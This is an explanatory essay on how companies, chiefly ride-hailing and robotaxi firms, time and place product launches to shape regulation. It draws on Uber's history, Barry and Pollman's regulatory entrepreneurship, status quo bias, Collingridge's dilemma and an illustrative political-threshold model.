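# How AI companies use the timing and place of launches to influence regulation

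## What companies choose, and who makes the rules

AI companies decide when and where to release their products, and those decisions can affect the laws that later govern those products. Driverless taxis are a clear example because American law on them varies widely by place. Texas legislators allowed cars with no human operator in 2017, when Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, was testing its cars in Austin but had no ride service there (Texas Public Radio, 2017). On 12 November 2026, a committee of the Washington, D.C. council voted down a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis in the city (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). In late 2026, driverless taxis could lawfully carry passengers in Austin but not in Washington.

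### The four choices

A company chooses when and where to launch a product first, whether to begin with a pilot (a deployment limited in size, place or time and presented as a trial), and whether to withdraw the product or withhold it from some places. It usually has ordinary business reasons for these choices, and anyone who suspects a political reason has to account for those first.

A launch date depends mainly on whether the product works and how long the company can pay its engineers before it earns anything. Rules can also delay a launch. In California, a maker of light self-driving vehicles must log at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can run a commercial driverless service, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that in 20 days, while five cars would need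 200. So a rich company can launch earlier than a poor one even if neither considered politics when choosing the date.

Weather and streets strongly affect which city a self-driving car company chooses first. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger transport in the state, gave the first permit for a driverless passenger service to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and excluded heavy rain, fog and smoke as well as hail, sleet and snow. A company working under such limits will prefer a mild, dry city, whatever the local politicians think of the company. It will also want enough passengers in a small area to keep the cars busy.

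Pilots let engineers find faults while few people can be hurt, and they give a company some idea of what customers will pay for. Sometimes a regulator will permit only a pilot. In 2018 the CPUC opened pilot programmes in which companies could carry passengers in test cars but could not charge them. It did not add programmes that allowed fares until November 2020, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

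Companies withdraw products that lose money, and they withhold products from places where translation, customer support or legal advice would cost more than sales would bring in. Software companies can do this by geofencing, which means using technical or contractual restrictions to limit where a product is available. Decisions based on legal risk are harder to classify as purely commercial. A company that stays out of a country because it does not know how courts will interpret a new law is making a commercial decision, but it is reacting to a political act and may be happy for legislators to notice.

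Companies launching self-driving cars also decide whether to put a trained person at the wheel, ready to take over. The CPUC calls cars with such a person "drivered" and has separate permits for drivered and driverless service. Driverless service still involves people, since the CPUC requires its driverless pilots to maintain a communication link between passengers and remote operators throughout each ride. When reading company announcements, it matters whether there is a driver, because a "robotaxi launch" with a trained employee at the wheel is a much smaller step, technically and often legally, than one without.

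### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated how manufacturers build vehicles, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. Cities manage their own streets, and city or county boards have usually controlled taxis, often by capping the number of cabs.

The federal government regulates vehicle design and states have mostly regulated driving, but self-driving cars don't fit this division well because the vehicle is also the driver. Federal officials have proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, and that is clearly a design question. But in July 2026 they were also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road,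 according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

In California, a company needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for a ride in a self-driving car. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the car, and the California Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service. Cities have much less say, though under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can order self-driving cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of the message. San Francisco has taken its complaints about Waymo to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Washington, D.C. is unusual because its council acts as both a city council and a state legislature, so a single committee could stop driverless taxis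 there.

The European Union divides the work differently. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must agree to them. The general law on approving motor vehicles went through this procedure (Council of the EU, 2017). After a law passes, the Commission often fills in the technical detail. On 5 August 2022, for example, it issued the rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles (European Commission, 2022). Member states also take part at this stage, through a committee that approved the automated-driving rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU Type Approval rules for automated vehicles Level 3 and beyond*, those rules let member states approve up to 1,500 vehicles of each model a year.

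National regulators grant the approvals. In Germany, this is the Federal Motor Transport Authority, according to VDA, the German car industry's association. A manufacturer that wants to launch in Europe under the existing rules therefore deals with a national regulator, but to change the rules it deals with the EU and many national governments.

### Prior approval, later enforcement and preemption

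California requires prior approval for self-driving cars, a rule that forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to launch commercially. Each testing phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy lorries, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Even then, the DMV can limit the size of the fleet, where it drives, how fast and in what weather. It can also revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which Covington points out the regulations leave undefined.

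The other approach is to let people act and punish them if they break the rules or cause harm. US federal vehicle safety law works this way. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told a maker of tow-truck bodies, in reply to a 1971 letter, that it "does not 'approve' vehicles". The agency runs its own compliance tests and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

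If officials do nothing, a product that needs prior approval stays off the market, while one subject only to enforcement after launch stays on it unless officials gather evidence and start proceedings. A company that hopes to get ahead of lawmakers therefore has far more room to do so where enforcement comes after launch. Some systems combine the two approaches. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to hold a state authorization for commercial driverless operation, but an applicant qualifies largely by acknowledging that its vehicles meet a written list of conditions, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

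Preemption happens when a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate something. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars and barred local governments from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on their operation, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017). Austin therefore cannot pass its own laws on driverless cars, as the Austin Monitor has noted. Companies can make their case once, to the state, instead of to each city. Some members of Congress want to limit the states in a similar way. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption makes a single decision matter more, but it need not favour companies, since a strict state law can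 also override a lenient city's rules.

### Lobbying, arbitrage and regulatory entrepreneurship

Companies that dislike a rule can respond in several ways, which people often confuse. Suppose a company that makes small pavement delivery robots already operates legally in one state, and the legislature there proposes a yearly fee of $500 per robot. The company sends somebody to the hearing to argue that $100 would be fairer. This is lobbying, in which a company tries to persuade officials, usually to protect a business it already has. Companies often lobby openly. When a Texas House committee took up the 2017 driverless-car bill, representatives of General Motors and Waymo testified in favour, and the Texas House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017) lists no witness against it.

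A neighbouring state treats any powered device over 100 pounds as a motor vehicle and lets lighter ones use the pavement. The robot weighs 110 pounds. The engineers fit a smaller battery that brings it down to 98 pounds, and the company launches the next month. This is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its business to fall under the most favourable existing rules without trying to change them. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes two kinds. In "categorical" arbitrage, a company moves from one legal category to another, as with the lighter battery. In "jurisdictional" arbitrage, it moves from one place's law to another's. Pollman's example of the second is Facebook, which changed its terms before the EU's strict privacy law took effect to move the handling of 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters.

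A third state bans powered devices from pavements, so the company cannot comply by changing the battery. It raises money from investors on the understanding that it will get the ban lifted, and budgets for that campaign. This is regulatory entrepreneurship, which Pollman and Barry define in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) as going into a business whose plan relies to a significant degree on getting the law changed. The definition concerns the business plan rather than the tactics, so it applies whether the company puts 300 robots on the streets first and argues later or waits for the legislature to act.

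Arbitrage stops working when too few places have suitable law. Pollman (2019) observes in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* that the scooter company Bird did not launch only in cities with favourable rules, because doing so would have limited its growth and its ability to raise money. Companies also combine arbitrage with efforts to change the law. Uber classified its drivers as non-employees, a form of arbitrage, while it worked to change taxi law. Regulatory entrepreneurship has no sharp boundary. In an earlier draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) concede that it is "a matter of degree" how important legal change must be to a company's plan before the label applies.

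### Evidence of a political motive

To show that a company made a launch decision to influence lawmakers, one needs evidence about the decision itself. That the law later changed in the company's favour is not enough.

Internal documents are the best evidence that a company timed or placed a launch to influence regulation. If an executive writes that the service should open before the council votes, so that voters will already be using it, the intent is clear. Documents like that usually come out through lawsuits, leaks or official inquiries, and for most launches nobody outside the company has seen any. Documents written for investors are easier to get but are weaker evidence. Barry and Pollman cite the registration statement for Tesla's stock offering, in which Tesla acknowledged that it would have to obtain state and local permits and "persuade customers, suppliers and regulators" that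 its business model was sound. Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to buyers, which many states prohibited. But companies write these statements to warn investors about risks. This one is decent evidence that Tesla expected to need the agreement of officials, but no evidence that it timed or placed any particular launch to get it. Barry and Pollman also write that Google entered the self-driving business intending to convince states to open their roads. That is plausible, but they seem to infer it from the business's need for legal change, and the claim concerns the whole line of business rather than a particular launch.

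Public statements that tie a decision to a bill are the next best evidence of political intent. A company that announces it will leave a state if a certain bill passes plainly wants legislators to take its departure into account. The departure itself might not be political, since the bill could make the business unprofitable. But if the company operates without complaint in other places with similar rules, that explanation looks weak.

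Timing is the weakest evidence on its own. If a council takes up a subject every month, almost any launch will fall close to a vote, so a launch two weeks before one may be a coincidence. A permit may have just come through, the company may have completed its test miles, a competitor may have been about to open, or the snow may have melted. The vote becomes a good explanation only if none of these explains the date. The question is whether the company would have done the same thing on the same day if no lawmaker had been paying attention.

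 Often the answer will be "probably, but perhaps not quite so fast", since a decision can have commercial and political reasons at once.

A launch can also influence lawmakers when nobody intended it to. A company may pick a city for its weather, and a year later the council has to consider thousands of residents who use the service and complaints from those who don't. The influence can also work against the company, through incidents it presumably didn't plan. In San Francisco, traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power outage brought public scrutiny of self-driving cars, DiFeliciantonio reported. Claims Journal described federal work on driving behaviour that responded to mishaps involving autonomous vehicles.

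## How ride-hailing companies launched first and changed the law afterwards

American cities that capped taxis usually did so by limiting licences, one for each cab. In New York these licences, called medallions, rose from about 12,000 to about 13,000 in seventy-five years, according to Barry and Pollman. Uber, which began in San Francisco in 2010, added almost 12,000 cars for hire to New York's streets in four years. Officials in many of the places where it opened thought it was breaking the law. Even so, by 2018 ride-hailing companies were operating legally in all fifty states and Washington, D.C., according to Graves, Rizer and Kane's *Beyond Legal Operation* (2018).

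### From launch to legalisation

In 2012 Uber added UberX, in which people carry passengers in their own cars, and Lyft and Sidecar opened similar services in San Francisco. Flores and Rayle, in *How cities use regulation for innovation*, describe serious doubts about whether these services were legal, and conflict over them inside the regulatory agencies. The companies argued that taxi law did not apply to them because they were only brokers between passengers and independent drivers. Kang (2024) notes in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that, on this view, they did not need medallions, taxi-level insurance or fingerprint checks on drivers. The argument wasn't absurd, since the old taxi ordinances weren't written with phone apps in mind. But Barry and Pollman observe that companies of this kind interpret the law very favourably to themselves, and that their main concern is not whether the interpretation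 is correct.

Officials in several cities and states tried to stop the companies. San Francisco's transit regulators reportedly sent Uber a cease-and-desist demand early on, and Uber ignored it. Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles fined Uber and Lyft, while Austin impounded two Lyft cars and cited the drivers for lacking chauffeur's licences, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In 2014, Lyft kept to its plan to open in New York after three agencies had told it to stop. The state attorney general's office went to court that July, complaining that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York and set up shop".

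The companies kept operating, and Uber used low fares to grow. It usually kept a fifth of each fare. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it cut fares by 25% but paid drivers as if fares hadn't changed. On a ride that had cost $20, the passenger now paid $15, the driver still received $16, and Uber lost a dollar. Press reports in 2015 put its operating losses at $470 million on revenue of $410 million. Passengers took 140 million rides in 2014, according to The New York Review of Books.

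Some observers saw a political purpose in the low fares. A *Wired* journalist wrote in 2014 that Uber was cultivating constituents who would complain if an official tried to take the service away. A California legislator who sponsored a bill to regulate Uber said it wanted to become "the bully you didn't want to mess with". Both were outsiders interpreting Uber's motives. Ride-hailing companies have a commercial reason to grow fast, because more riders attract more drivers and more drivers mean shorter waits. Investors at the time also rewarded start-ups for growth over profit. Uber would probably have subsidised fares even where taxi law was friendly. There is much stronger evidence that Uber used its riders politically, because it did so in public.

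When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of them emailed him within a few days, and he worked through the weekend to reply. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and several weeks later Uber and Lyft had temporary permits. It is unclear how much of this was due to the emails and how much to the lobbyists. After the Illinois legislature passed a restrictive bill, Uber put a petition on the app's opening screen asking the governor to veto it, and 25,000 people signed in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill, and Uber's lobbyists then defeated an attempt to override the veto.

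In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan that July.

Uber also used geography. Portland, Oregon, would not let it operate, so in July 2014 it opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. It launched UberX in Portland itself that December, still without permission, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition supporting it in the first four hours. The mayor complained that the company had "surrounded us, then put the pressure on".

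Regulators legalised ride-hailing in some places and legislatures did so in others. The California Public Utilities Commission adopted its first ride-hailing rules in September 2013, about a year after UberX and Lyft started. Pennsylvania's legislature acted while Philadelphia was trying to enforce the old law. On 5 October 2016 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that the city's parking authority, which regulates taxis there, would crack down on Uber and Lyft again. By 24 October legislators had sent the governor a bill to legalise ride-hailing.

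By January 2018, more than four in five states had passed laws overriding local rules on ride-hailing, according to *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by NELP, which campaigns for low-wage workers and opposes the companies. In Texas, where Uber and Lyft had left Austin over that city's rules, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that barred local governments from setting tighter rules than the state's, The Nation reported. The companies had a model policy ready for legislators to adopt, and Wen (2024) has examined how far state legislatures took it up. NELP objects that mostly white legislatures were blocking local programmes that benefited drivers, who were mostly people of colour and immigrants.

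### Barry and Pollman's explanation

Barry and Pollman identify four tactics used by Uber and similar companies. They operate in a legal grey area or break the law outright, try to grow "too big to ban" before officials act, mobilise their users, and lobby in the ordinary way. Growing too big to ban depends on expanding faster than officials can respond. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, gave the example of Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers. He expected it to be an established global business before hotels had reacted and officials had then debated, drafted, amended, passed and enforced a rule.

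The tactics suit some businesses much better than others. A company needs to add customers quickly and cheaply, which an advertising agency can't do because each client needs custom work. It also needs frequent contact with its users, and it helps to know where they live so that it can direct them to their representatives. Users' incomes also matter. Research that Barry and Pollman cite finds that American laws are most likely to change when high earners want the change, though people on modest incomes are more sympathetic in advertisements. Uber had both groups, and its New York advertisements featured drivers who had struggled to find jobs or pay their mortgages before they joined.

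Political scientists explain this sort of alliance with a story about Baptists and bootleggers. Both wanted limits on the sale of liquor, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they sold liquor illegally. The Baptists made the law respectable, while the bootleggers quietly paid for the political work. Barry and Pollman describe companies such as Uber as bootleggers "who create their own Baptists".

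Whether a company can launch first and change the law afterwards depends as much on the law as on the business. If the only penalty is a modest fine, the company can pay it and carry on, but executives tend to be careful when they may go to prison. Barry and Pollman give the example of mobile payment firms in states where unlicensed money transfer is a felony. State and local rules are easier to change than national ones because a company can start where its chances are best, wait for a sympathetic mayor, and lose in some places without losing everywhere. Its money also goes further in local politics. The candidates for mayor of New York had raised about $35 million two months before the 2013 election, while spending on the 2012 federal elections came to about $7 billion. Petitions work better on elected politicians than on judges, especially unelected judges.

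Start-ups are well placed to try these tactics. They have no existing business that a change in the law could damage, and in the 2010s their investors were willing to fund years of losses. The big car manufacturers had failed for decades to weaken state laws against direct car sales, but Tesla, founded in 2003, won exceptions to them.

Barry and Pollman think the results can be good for lawmaking. Some laws greatly benefit a few people and slightly harm everyone else. Medallion owners gained a great deal from the limit on taxis and defended it, while a rider who waited ten minutes longer for a cab had little reason to give up an evening for a council meeting. A company that would profit from repeal has a reason to campaign for it, and can let riders join the campaign by tapping a screen.

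Barry and Pollman also see several ways for companies' efforts to change the law to go wrong. A factory that wants weaker limits on river pollution may easily win support in its own town, because the people who would suffer live and vote in cities downstream. Users may also misjudge their own interests or lack the information to judge them, as with gambling. A company may improve one rule and worsen another. Uber, for example, opened up the taxi market but often pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted. A company may also win a change that benefits nobody else, as when New Jersey passed a law that allowed Tesla four dealerships and in effect covered no other manufacturer. Barry and Pollman are still "cautiously optimistic", mainly about state and local law, because users who campaign for a company presumably gain from its success. That reasoning seems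 fair for Uber's riders but hardly applies to people who never used the service and still shared the streets with it.

### How long the states took

Deerfield and Elert (2022), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, found that states with more regulatory freedom, which roughly means lighter regulation, legalised ride-hailing sooner after it launched. They measured the time between the local launch, which was often illegal, and the state law that legalised the service. A regulatory void, in their sense, arises when a new kind of business clashes with existing rules. They based their hypothesis on public choice theory, which explains political decisions by the interests of the people who make them.

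The finding is about how quickly states changed their laws, which matters because a company that launches illegally has to pay for lawyers, fines and subsidies until the law changes. A state that takes one year is far cheaper to enter than one that takes four. But the study compares states that already differed in many ways. Lightly regulated states may also have had weaker taxi lobbies, more sympathetic governors or more conservative voters, any of which could have led to an early law. The companies also chose when to launch in each state, and so when the wait began. If they launched early where they expected a hard fight, perhaps to reach big cities with many customers, the waits there would look longer partly for that reason.

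The data also cannot show that launching first caused legalisation, because the study has no comparison group of similar states where the companies asked for permission and waited. According to Bruckler (2018), Deerfield had reported a similar result in 2018 in research that the Charles Koch Foundation funded. The foundation favours free markets, which is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the work but hardly a reason to dismiss it.

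### Who spoke for riders and drivers

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) followed Uber through American cities, state legislatures and courts in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. In their account, Uber successfully disregarded the existing taxi rules, and politicians then left those rules in place and wrote separate ones for ride-hailing. They call this outcome "challenger capture" because a newcomer bent regulation in its own favour, as economists had long described established firms doing. They doubt that Uber's users had much power of their own.

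Riders and drivers took part through what Collier and colleagues call surrogate representation. They were too scattered to organise themselves, so they depended on powerful parties that shared their goals. Riders did quite well because they and Uber both wanted the service to continue. Drivers wanted that too, but they did worse because they also wanted higher pay and the protections of employees, which Uber opposed. Their complaints about employment status went to the courts instead, mostly through plaintiffs' lawyers, and had not succeeded by 2018.

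California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that treated app-based drivers as independent contractors, fits this account well. Uber and several other companies wrote its text, though it became law as the Protect App-Based Drivers and Services Act (Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud, 2026). Since then, Washington State has set drivers' pay and benefits through a 2022 statute, and Massachusetts and California have given drivers collective bargaining rights. So the terms Uber obtained at legalisation were not permanent.

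### Where the sequence failed

UberPop, Uber's European service in which unlicensed drivers used their own cars, never became legal in the Netherlands. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*, a case study of Uber's campaign there, describes the company as following its usual order of launching first and asking the government for permission later. Users liked the service, which gave Uber pragmatic legitimacy, the study's term for acceptance based on usefulness. Uber could not turn this support into a change in the taxi law, and it withdrew UberPop in 2015.

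The study gives two connected reasons. Dutch taxi regulation was highly institutionalised, meaning that established rules and organisations were hard to dislodge, and a popular app did not by itself give anybody in that system a reason to rewrite the law. Uber's efforts to change the rules were also not aligned with each other. A company will have trouble getting a ministry to trust it as a partner in drafting new rules while its drivers are breaking the current ones.

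Dutch taxi law was also national, so Uber had to win over a single national government. Barry and Pollman would expect this to be harder than in the United States, where Uber could lose in one city, open in a suburb and ask the state to overrule the city. But one country isn't enough to tell which of these obstacles mattered most.

France passed a transport law that made UberPop illegal, but Uber refused to close the service. When the police cracked down, the company paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising on the radio. The general manager of Uber France explained the offer to drivers: "if you get fined, come to us and we'll support you." This worked as long as the only penalties were fines on drivers. Prosecutors then charged Uber's executives, and the company could not stand trial in their place. Uber suspended UberPop in France in July 2015, and the executives' trial was still pending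 that autumn.

Some victories didn't last. New York's council imposed a cap on ride-hailing vehicles in August 2018, three years after the petitions and the "de Blasio" button had made the mayor abandon his proposed cap. Kang compares the process to a continuing public referendum and writes that the public's answer may change over time. He also points out that launching first has failed in other industries, including electric scooters. Launching first lets voters judge a service by experience, and bad experiences, such as tripping over a scooter on the pavement, can turn them against it.

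Popularity helped companies least in federal court. Napster, a file-sharing program, let its users exchange copyrighted music. The record industry sued, and the publicity brought in more users, but Napster lost and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lobbied Congress and the federal communications regulator before and after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014, and it also went bankrupt. Both companies were sued under national law by private plaintiffs. Kang argues that the private plaintiffs were the decisive factor, because a competitor who can sue has no reason to care how many people love the product. Taxi companies also sued over Uber and Lyft, but courts largely dismissed their claims.

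### Which of these conditions an AI product may lack

Uber could enter a city cheaply because its drivers brought the cars. Deighton-Smith notes in a case study for the OECD that private cars and part-time drivers let ride-hailing companies respond to changes in demand without keeping large fleets that stand idle for much of the day. A robotaxi company has to acquire, insure, clean and repair its cars, and in California it must complete test mileage before it earns a fare. A chatbot company is closer to Uber in this respect because, although training the model costs a great deal, the company can then offer it in another city or country at little extra cost.

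Enforcement was weak partly because it fell on drivers one at a time. Officials had to catch cars that looked like any other private car, and the fines were small next to Uber's budget. Even when Portland's auditor penalised Uber itself, for breaking the city's lobbying rules, the maximum fine was $2,000. Robotaxis are conspicuous and belong to known fleets, and where the operator needs a permit, a regulator can stop every car at once by suspending the permit. Uber usually kept operating when ordered to stop, which would be very risky for such an operator. Makers of general AI software often need no permit to launch, so officials may have nothing to suspend.

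Riders saw the benefits of ride-hailing immediately and used the app often enough to remember them. Only some AI products have users like that. For example, an employer may buy software to screen job applicants, who didn't choose it and may not know it exists. The software's maker can lobby alongside the employers who buy it, but it has no large group of users to mobilize with a notification.

Except for the losses of people who had invested in taxis, the harms of ride-hailing were mostly spread thinly across the public. Technical.ly cites a survey around Denver in which 22.2% of riders would otherwise have used public transport and 12.2% would not have travelled, so the service added cars to the roads. It also cites a study of metropolitan areas that associated the arrival of ride-hailing with an 8.9% fall in public transport ridership and a 4.5% rise in the duration of congestion. Few people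 delayed by an extra minute of traffic would blame Uber, and fewer would complain to the council. When a driverless car injures someone, the victim and everybody who reads the news know which company to blame.

Uber could ask councillors to consider the drivers who would lose their income if the city banned it. Robotaxi companies cannot make this argument because they have no drivers. Barry and Pollman noted in 2016 that the public worried Google's self-driving cars would eliminate thousands of jobs.

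## Why a service already running is harder to stop

Ride-hailing companies survived in many cities partly because, by the time officials acted, closing them down would have hurt a lot of people. An early launch can create a fait accompli, a change made before the people entitled to decide on it have done so. They must then either accept the change or take on the burden of undoing it, which usually grows over time for several reasons.

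### Users, suppliers and money already spent

Before a driverless taxi service opens, nobody knows who its regular riders will be. Someone who cannot drive at night may end up using it four times a week, but has no reason to write to a councillor about a service that doesn't exist yet. A year later she has rented a flat without a parking space because of it, so closing the service would now hurt her more than never opening it would have. Her neighbours may have put up with slower traffic, but each of them has lost only a little. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the benefits of new technology tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to come later and fall on everybody.

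Workers and suppliers also come to depend on a service. A driverless fleet provides work for cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, and rent for the owner of its depot. Other organisations often come to depend on software. If a clinic has rebuilt its booking system around one company's AI model, banning that model would disrupt appointments, whatever the clinic's staff think of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

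Money already spent also changes the decision, even for an official who reasons perfectly. Suppose a depot and charging network costs $50 million to build and $5 million a year to run, lasts six years, and benefits the city by $12 million a year. Before anyone builds it, the total benefits come to $72 million and the total costs to $80 million, so the city should refuse. Once it exists, the $50 million is spent whatever the city does. Keeping the network open brings $72 million in benefits for $30 million in running costs, so the city should let it run. Closing it would also bring new costs, such as refunds, broken leases and perhaps a lawsuit.

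Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator who learns whether an activity is harmful only after it has started. If letting the activity continue would do 30 units of further harm and undoing it would cost 40, the regulator should let it continue, even if with hindsight it should have blocked the activity at the start. A company that expects this has a reason to make its product hard to undo. Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 and later began integrating the two platforms, making a break-up harder. They infer the integration from an outage that hit both services in October 2021. The integration isn't evidence of motive, since a company has ordinary engineering reasons to merge two messaging systems.

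### The pull of the existing state of affairs

People also tend to stick with what they already have. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. Some students were told they had inherited cash, so none of the four was the existing choice. Others were told that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing in tax and fees. Across the questions, students chose an option more often when it was the existing one.

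Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of status quo bias with a hypothetical election, which they offered as a metaphor and not as an explanation of real elections. Between two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither held office, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%.

The finding has mostly held up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of about 300 Americans each, after registering their plans. They found the bias in choices about a budget, investments and a job, but no substantial support for it in a choice of car colour. One common explanation for the bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Another is that people regret a bad outcome more when it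 came from acting than from doing nothing.

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the existing state of affairs, works against a robotaxi company before launch but in its favour once the cars have run for a year and become familiar. How much this moves legislators is uncertain, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser's subjects were answering hypothetical questions and had no voters to please. The bias was also weaker where people had stronger preferences, so it probably matters more for voters who are fairly indifferent to robotaxis than for a taxi driver who expects to lose his job.

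### Slow legislatures and Collingridge's dilemma

A bill to stop a service usually has to get through a committee, two chambers and a governor, and its opponents need to win at only one stage. Texas legislators meet in regular session only every other year. A company that launches there in July, just after a session ends, has about eighteen months before the next one starts, unless the governor calls a special session.

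Legislators could avoid the problem by acting early, but then they would know less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know its effects, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

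Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma much more often than they read the remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they never depended on one, and to prefer designs that people could correct after a mistake. He also favoured many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A city that relies on one robotaxi company for its night transport has less freedom to restrict or suspend that company than a city with three companies and a night bus.

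The dilemma is weaker for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology can cause harm in an old way. Engineers understood air pollution well enough for regulators to set rules for a new kind of engine without waiting to see what it did. Regulators still let millions of dirty cars onto the roads first, but they did clean them up afterwards. Aviation and nuclear power also have good safety records, because engineers built in several layers of protection and a limited number of expert organisations ran the systems. The hard cases include risks that depend on how people behave and technologies that are loosely defined and spread widely.

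By that standard, regulators should find a robotaxi's collisions easier to manage than its effect on where people choose to live. A general chatbot seems even harder to manage, since its effects depend largely on how millions of people use it.

### A model of when lawmakers are too late

A small model shows how these costs combine with the speed of a legislature. It is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Let N be the number of regular riders. Some opposition, k0, exists however small the service is, for example from taxi owners. Each rider adds a little more opposition, k, because more rides mean more traffic and more complaints. On the other side, each rider would lose c if the service closed, and closing it has a fixed cost, S, for things like lawsuits and broken contracts. Lawmakers stop the service when

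k0 + kN > cN + S.

If each new rider adds more support (c) than opposition (k), the service is safe once the number of riders, N, reaches (k0 − S)/(c − k), where k0 is the opposition and S the support it would have with no riders. For example, if k0 = 100, S = 20, c = 0.010 and k = 0.002, in units of political pressure, the threshold is 80/0.008, or 10,000 riders. A company that starts with 1,250 riders and doubles its ridership every three months reaches the threshold in nine months.

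| Months after launch | Riders | Opposition | Loss to riders plus cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 102.5 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 105 | 45 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 110 | 70 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 20,000 | 140 | 220 |

Opposition to the service grows throughout the year after launch, but support grows faster. A legislature that could easily have stopped the service at launch can no longer do so if it takes twelve months to act. An agency that can issue an emergency rule within six months can still stop it.

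The company can also lower the threshold by signing contracts that raise the cost of reversal. If that cost rises from 20 to 60, the company needs only 5,000 riders and is safe after six months, so the emergency rule would also come too late. Fast growth is harder for a robotaxi company than it was for Uber, whose drivers brought their own cars.

Now suppose that a car badly injures someone in the twelfth month, and people start to see every ride as a danger, so k rises from 0.002 to 0.012, which is above c. Opposition jumps to 340 while the cost of stopping stays at 220, so lawmakers stop the service. Growing faster would not have helped, because with k above c, each additional rider adds more opposition than support. In California, Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

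Even a milder accident can leave a company exposed again. If k rises only to 0.009, still below c, the threshold rises from 10,000 riders to 80,000, and a company with 20,000 riders falls below it.

The model leaves out a good deal. The first riders probably care more about the service than later ones, so c should fall as the service grows. Lawmakers also care about some people more than others. The model measures only political pressure, so a service can be safe from lawmakers in the model and still be bad for the city.

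### The value of waiting

Officials who can still block a launch have to decide whether to allow it now or wait until they know more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice about developing wild land. They showed that there is an extra reason to wait if development is irreversible and people may learn more about its consequences later. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

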